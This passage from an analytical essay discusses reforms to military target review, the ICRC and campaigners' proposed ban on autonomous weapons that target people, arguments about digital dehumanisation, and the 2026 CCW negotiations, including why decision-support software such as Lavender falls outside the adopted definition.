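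Displaying uncertainty before a strike could help if the numbers reflect how often similar classifications proved correct. Instead of only a score of 87, the file could show that analysts had later checked 100 people with similar scores and found that 71 were fighters. West Point cadets in the aircraft experiment relied more on advice that they believed had been extensively tested, so military reviewers may well respond to such information. It is hard to get because armies often cannot establish after an attack who the targeted person was, and sometimes do not try.

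The most useful addition to the file would be the evidence against the label. In Uruzgan this would have included the original reports of children, and at Minab the 2019 note that the building had changed. An analyst under pressure to produce targets has little reason to search hard for such evidence, so someone else should do it and record where they looked. "No contrary evidence found" means little if nobody checked who was using the phone. The search would take time, so an army might reasonably skip it when a missile is on its way, but it has much less excuse when the target is a fixed building or a man it has been watching for weeks.

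An army could also test its legal reviewers by mixing files on known civilians in with the real ones, blocking any strike on those civilians, and counting how many of the test files the lawyers reject. If they reject 12 out of 20, about two in five such errors may get through. This would provide the evidence that Ben Green asks civilian agencies to provide, though the test files would have to contain realistic mistakes.

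Labels should also expire. A person's status can change within minutes, so a reviewer should check it again just before an attack. Buildings need checking less often, but they still need it: the school at Minab kept its military label for about a decade. Rechecking 10,000 fixed sites every year, at half an hour each, would take 5,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for three analysts. That is little work for a military that planned to strike more than 1,000 targets in a day.

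These reforms mainly address wrong labels and deference. To catch a category that is too coarse, lawyers would have to examine its definition and some of the program's training examples before analysts or software apply it to anyone. They would have to do this again whenever commanders broaden the category.

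## The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people

A legal reviewer could approve the imagined drone for open ground if its error rates were low enough. The ICRC and a large group of campaigners want a treaty that would prevent such approvals by banning all autonomous weapons that target people, however well they perform in tests.

Heyns, a legal scholar, warned the UN about autonomous weapons in 2013 as its expert on extrajudicial killings. Heyns (2017) divided the objections to them into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is whether machines can tell lawful targets from protected people, and a sufficiently accurate machine would resolve this objection. The second is whether a machine should have the power of life and death over anyone, which would remain in question even if the machine never mislabelled anyone.

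### What the ban would cover

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) sets out wording for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and on those with a target profile that represents people in some other way. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The second category would cover weapons such as a drone that recognises a human shape from 200 metres away.

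The ICRC also wants to ban weapons whose behaviour people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons, but only against military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and missiles, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also restrict how long and how widely these weapons operate, and require that a human supervisor be able to step in and switch them off.

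| Weapon or software | Under the ICRC's proposal |
|---|---|
| Drone that searches a trench line for soldiers and attacks them | Banned |
| Drone that searches for ordinary trucks | Not allowed, because such a truck is a military objective only while an army uses it as one |
| Munition that seeks out tanks | Allowed within limits |
| Ship's gun that shoots down missiles by itself | Allowed within limits |
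| Drone that locks on to a soldier its pilot has picked | Unaffected, because a person selected the target |
| Program that lists suspected militants for officers to approve | Unaffected |

The ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature would also close a loophole. If a treaty banned only the targeting of people, an army could program its drones to attack motorcycles, and a moving motorcycle always has a rider. Lawyers could dispute whether "motorcycle" is a profile that represents a person. The ICRC's limit would make that question unnecessary, because a motorcycle is not a military objective by nature.

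Human Rights Watch (2016) once called for an absolute ban on fully autonomous weapons, but its position is now closer to the ICRC's. *A Hazard to Human Rights* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) proposes banning weapons that target people and weapons that operate without "meaningful human control", and regulating the rest. The second ban differs from the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons. A drone sent to destroy every tank in a province over the next month might behave predictably, but nobody would have meaningful control over it. The ICRC would address that drone through its limits on how long and over what area a weapon can operate. Human Rights Watch also wants the treaty to cover police forces and to include a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force.

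In a 2019 policy note, Article 36, an organisation named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, supported a ban on autonomous weapons that target people but warned that it would not be enough. Many of the organisation's objections to these weapons also apply to weapons aimed at objects. It also opposed limiting the rules to "lethal" weapons, since a weapon can maim people without killing them.

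Human Rights Watch helped to found Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of 270 organisations, so their aims are nearly the same, but the campaign has put more emphasis on speed. In August, its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged states to begin negotiations at once, in any forum, and finish within a year. The draft text that states were discussing did not include the ban on targeting people, but the campaign was willing to start from that text and press for the ban during the negotiations.

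### The argument from digital dehumanisation

Campaigners answer "should they do it?" with an argument about dignity. Automated Decision Research's *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* (2023), a paper from the campaign's research team, defines digital dehumanisation as a process that reduces people to data and then uses the data to make decisions that harm them. For weapons, the argument goes roughly as follows:

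1. An autonomous weapon that targets people applies force when sensor data match a stored pattern.
2. Between activation and strike, no human being considers the particular person it hits.
3. Killing someone deliberately when nobody has considered that person fails to respect their worth as a human being.
4. Such a killing therefore wrongs the person, even if they are a lawful target and the weapon has labelled them correctly.

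The first premise is true by definition. The second is true of most such weapons, though a supervisor watching a video feed might sometimes consider the person and call off the attack. The third is much harder to establish. Human Rights Watch supports it partly by pointing out that machines are not alive and so cannot understand the value of a human life. But a bullet can't understand it either, so a machine's lack of understanding matters only if the machine has taken over a decision that somebody with understanding should have made.

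Article 36 gives a better reason, which is that people who decide on an attack can always choose not to attack, even when someone fits the description of a valid target. A soldier who finds an enemy conscript washing in a stream may lawfully shoot him, but may also decide to spare him. A commander who activates a weapon against everyone matching a profile gives up that choice in advance. On this view, even a correctly labelled conscript loses the chance that a person would look at him and let him live.

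### Idealised soldiers and imaginary machines

The value of that chance depends on what soldiers are like. Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023) credits humans with a "unique capacity to identify with other human beings". Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues that critics who make such claims idealise the human soldier, comparing the machine with someone calm, perceptive and merciful when real soldiers are often frightened, exhausted, prejudiced or bent on revenge. There is plenty of evidence for this, such as the drone pilot in Uruzgan who called a child "guilty" for helping to load a vehicle.

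Heller's argument is a strong reply to people who say that machines will make too many mistakes, because machines should be compared with the soldiers an army actually has. It does not refute the third premise. If killing people without considering them is wrong, evidence that soldiers often do so shows that soldiers often wrong people too. Human Rights Watch accepts that people violate rights, sometimes egregiously, but says that they can also respect them, which a machine cannot. Still, Heller's point means that a ban would protect less. If only one soldier in a thousand would have spared the conscript, using the weapon instead deprives him of only a very small chance of being spared.

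A ban might also lead to more deaths. Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, argues in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that most proposed restrictions are ill informed and likely to put more people at risk. Suppose soldiers wrongly shoot eight protected people in every thousand encounters and an autonomous weapon would wrongly shoot three. Banning the weapon would then mean five more people wrongly shot per thousand encounters. Anyone who supports a ban on grounds of dignity has to accept those additional shootings or say how many would change their mind.

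No army has published figures showing that such a weapon exists. Article 36 calls arguments of this kind "imaginary techno-fixes", because they defend today's weapons by appealing to a machine that somebody might build later. That is a fair objection to permitting the weapons now, but it can't be used to defend the dignity argument, which is supposed to hold even for a perfect machine.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* defends autonomous weapons as compatible with the law, partly because machines can already recognise clear signs of surrender. This argument is about capability and doesn't address whether machines should target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using such weapons against people would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers. The ICRC is judging present machines on real battlefields,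 and the accuracy figures that might overturn its judgement don't exist.

An army might try to reduce the risk by clearing civilians out of an area before activating the weapon. Article 36 warns that anyone who stays may then be expected to show that they are not a target, which reverses the legal presumption of civilian status. The drones reportedly tested near Bakhmut were sent out on a similar basis. A farmer who had refused to leave his animals would have had no way to prove that he was a civilian.

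### Shells, mines and attack by category

Artillery crews don't consider individuals either. They fire at a map reference, and the shell kills whoever is there. If the third premise is right, a large share of the people killed in modern wars were wronged in the same way, yet few supporters of the ban want to abolish artillery.

Supporters of the ban can reply that a commander who orders a barrage chooses the place and time, often after a recent report about who is there, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know whom it will hit, or exactly when or where. This difference is real, but it concerns the attack as a whole, since a man hit by a shell received no more individual attention than one hit by a drone. The difference therefore supports a weaker premise, that somebody must judge each attack in its circumstances. That premise is easier to defend, but it leads more naturally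 to strict limits than to a ban. Sending a drone over one trench for five minutes, just after a commander has studied that trench, is closer to a barrage than to laying a mine that stays active for years.

Most states have outlawed anti-personnel landmines, and Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites this as a precedent for the proposed ban. According to the ICRC, though, states banned those mines because their effects were indiscriminate, so the precedent is weaker for weapons that can distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

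The law of war also permits attack by category, so an army cook is a lawful target just for being a combatant. But the law protects him as an individual as soon as he is unconscious or surrenders. A weapon that recognises only the category applies only half of this rule. This is a serious objection to the weapons, although it again concerns what machines can recognise.

The proposals fit the dignity argument poorly. A munition that seeks out tanks kills the crew inside without anyone considering them as individuals, so a ban based mainly on dignity would have to cover that munition too. Article 36 comes close to admitting this when it says that many of its objections apply equally to weapons aimed at objects, though it thinks such weapons may be justifiable in limited circumstances. The line between people and objects makes better sense as a protection against mistakes, because a soldier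 can stop being a lawful target within seconds, while a tank is always a military objective. On that basis the case for a ban is good, but it would weaken if armies could show that machines reliably recognise protected people.

### Judgement that soldiers no longer practise

Another argument is that soldiers who leave these decisions to machines will get worse at making them. None of the experiments tested this "moral deskilling". If an army automates the easy decisions, its soldiers could become worse at the hard ones, which they will still have to make when the machine fails, when they meet a situation its developers did not foresee, and when they write the target profiles for the next machine.

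The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Jack Shanahan had difficulty filling targeting posts, which suggests that an army can lose expertise by neglecting it, though he did not blame software. The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned their job before the scoring tool arrived, which may have helped them resist its wrong scores.

Practice doesn't guarantee good judgement either, as the Uruzgan crew showed. Soldiers also need to find out when they were wrong. An army that uses autonomous weapons could still provide practice and correction through regular exercises without software, so the risk that judgement will decay is a better argument for such training than for a ban. The risk also applies at least as much to decision-support software, which officers may use every day.

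### The text adopted in September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including one that bans blinding lasers. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft by consensus the elements of a possible agreement. The experts met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted their report on 4 September 2026.

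The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to the text. This is roughly the treaty's entire membership, but consensus means only that none of them objected. Far fewer had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts that group at over 70, up from 42 a year earlier.

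According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the text describes such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator, in a way that results in loss of life. Article 36 had warned against conditions like the requirement for loss of life. A weapon designed to injure people without killing them might fall outside the definition.

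The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarised the rest of the text at a preparatory meeting, according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons. It requires human judgement and control, and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also requires that people be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, and includes measures on responsibility.

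The July draft had prohibited using such weapons where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires, and had called for tests in realistic and varied conditions. The ICRC urged states to keep these provisions. Austria told the United Nations meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been deleted. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

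The July draft did not ban weapons that target people, and it dropped a rule in earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked for both the ban and the limit, but the chair's summary of the adopted text mentions neither. On 3 December, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) still called on states to "revisit" a specific ban.

The chair's summary does not mention automation bias either. This bias has fewer opportunities to cause harm when a weapon attacks without anyone's approval, but a commander may still trust the test results too much when activating the weapon, and a supervisor with a stop button may assume that the machine has detected something he hasn't.

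### The November decision

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the text. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted a draft a year sooner (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject.

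The conference agreed to less than Schialer had proposed. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, says the talks ended on 21 November with a pledge to develop new rules within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws said the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

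The Congressional Research Service (2024) reported that the US government did not support a ban, and summarised a 2018 American paper's argument that automated targeting can strike military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that before the November agreement, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding one. The 2018 argument is plausible for weapons that intercept missiles, but for weapons that pick out people it needs evidence that they make fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

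Russia told the United Nations meeting in September that existing law fully covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions or bans. It also said the weapons had big advantages for complying with the law. Russia accepts that humans must control them, but wants each state to decide how. A treaty on those terms would add little to the current system, in which each state already reviews its own weapons.

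Supporters of a ban could also pursue a treaty through a negotiating conference open to every country. Stop Killer Robots points out that a majority of the CCW's members, at least 65 states, can convene one. One or two opponents could not block the conference, but they could still refuse to join the resulting treaty, as the United States and Russia have refused to join the 1997 treaty on mines.

### Why decision-support software would escape

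Armies could obey the ban and still use Lavender and the Maven Smart System, because the adopted definition covers only weapons that attack without a human operator's intervention, and an officer who approves a name has intervened. The ICRC explicitly leaves decision-support systems out of its position paper. Stop Killer Robots cites reports of harm from military AI in Gaza and Iran to show that a treaty is urgent, but those reports mostly concern software that advised officers, which a ban on autonomous weapons would hardly affect.

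The dignity argument also applies to Lavender. A Lavender rating reduces a person to data and leads to a decision that harms him, so it fits Automated Decision Research's definition of digital dehumanisation just as well as a drone does. The argument's second premise is that nobody considers the particular person. If an officer spends 20 seconds checking that the target is a man, that premise is barely false. Someone who believes that the drone wrongs its victim should find it hard to say that this procedure respects the target.

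EJIL: Talk! points out that the September text might reach further than its drafters intended. Earlier versions, such as the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and components, but the final version requires only that they operate together. The new wording could include a program that analyses data for an autonomous weapon, and states might then have to review the program as part of the weapon. But if an officer has to approve each target before the weapon fires, the whole combination probably falls outside the definition. An army could therefore avoid a ban by keeping its software and adding people to approve the results.

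The general duty that Human Rights Watch proposes is more promising here because it would regulate the use of force rather than a particular kind of machine. If "meaningful human control" requires more than a click, a 20-second approval might violate that duty. Much would depend on how the treaty defines control, and Human Rights Watch has suggested components mainly for autonomous weapons, such as limits on where they operate. For software that recommends targets, a treaty would also need to specify what an officer must know before accepting a recommendation.

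Banning decision-support software outright would make little sense, since the term includes programs that could warn officers about a school beside a proposed target. States could instead agree on rules for how armies use the software's recommendations. The two years of talks are unlikely to produce such rules, because the talks concern weapons that operate with little or no human oversight.
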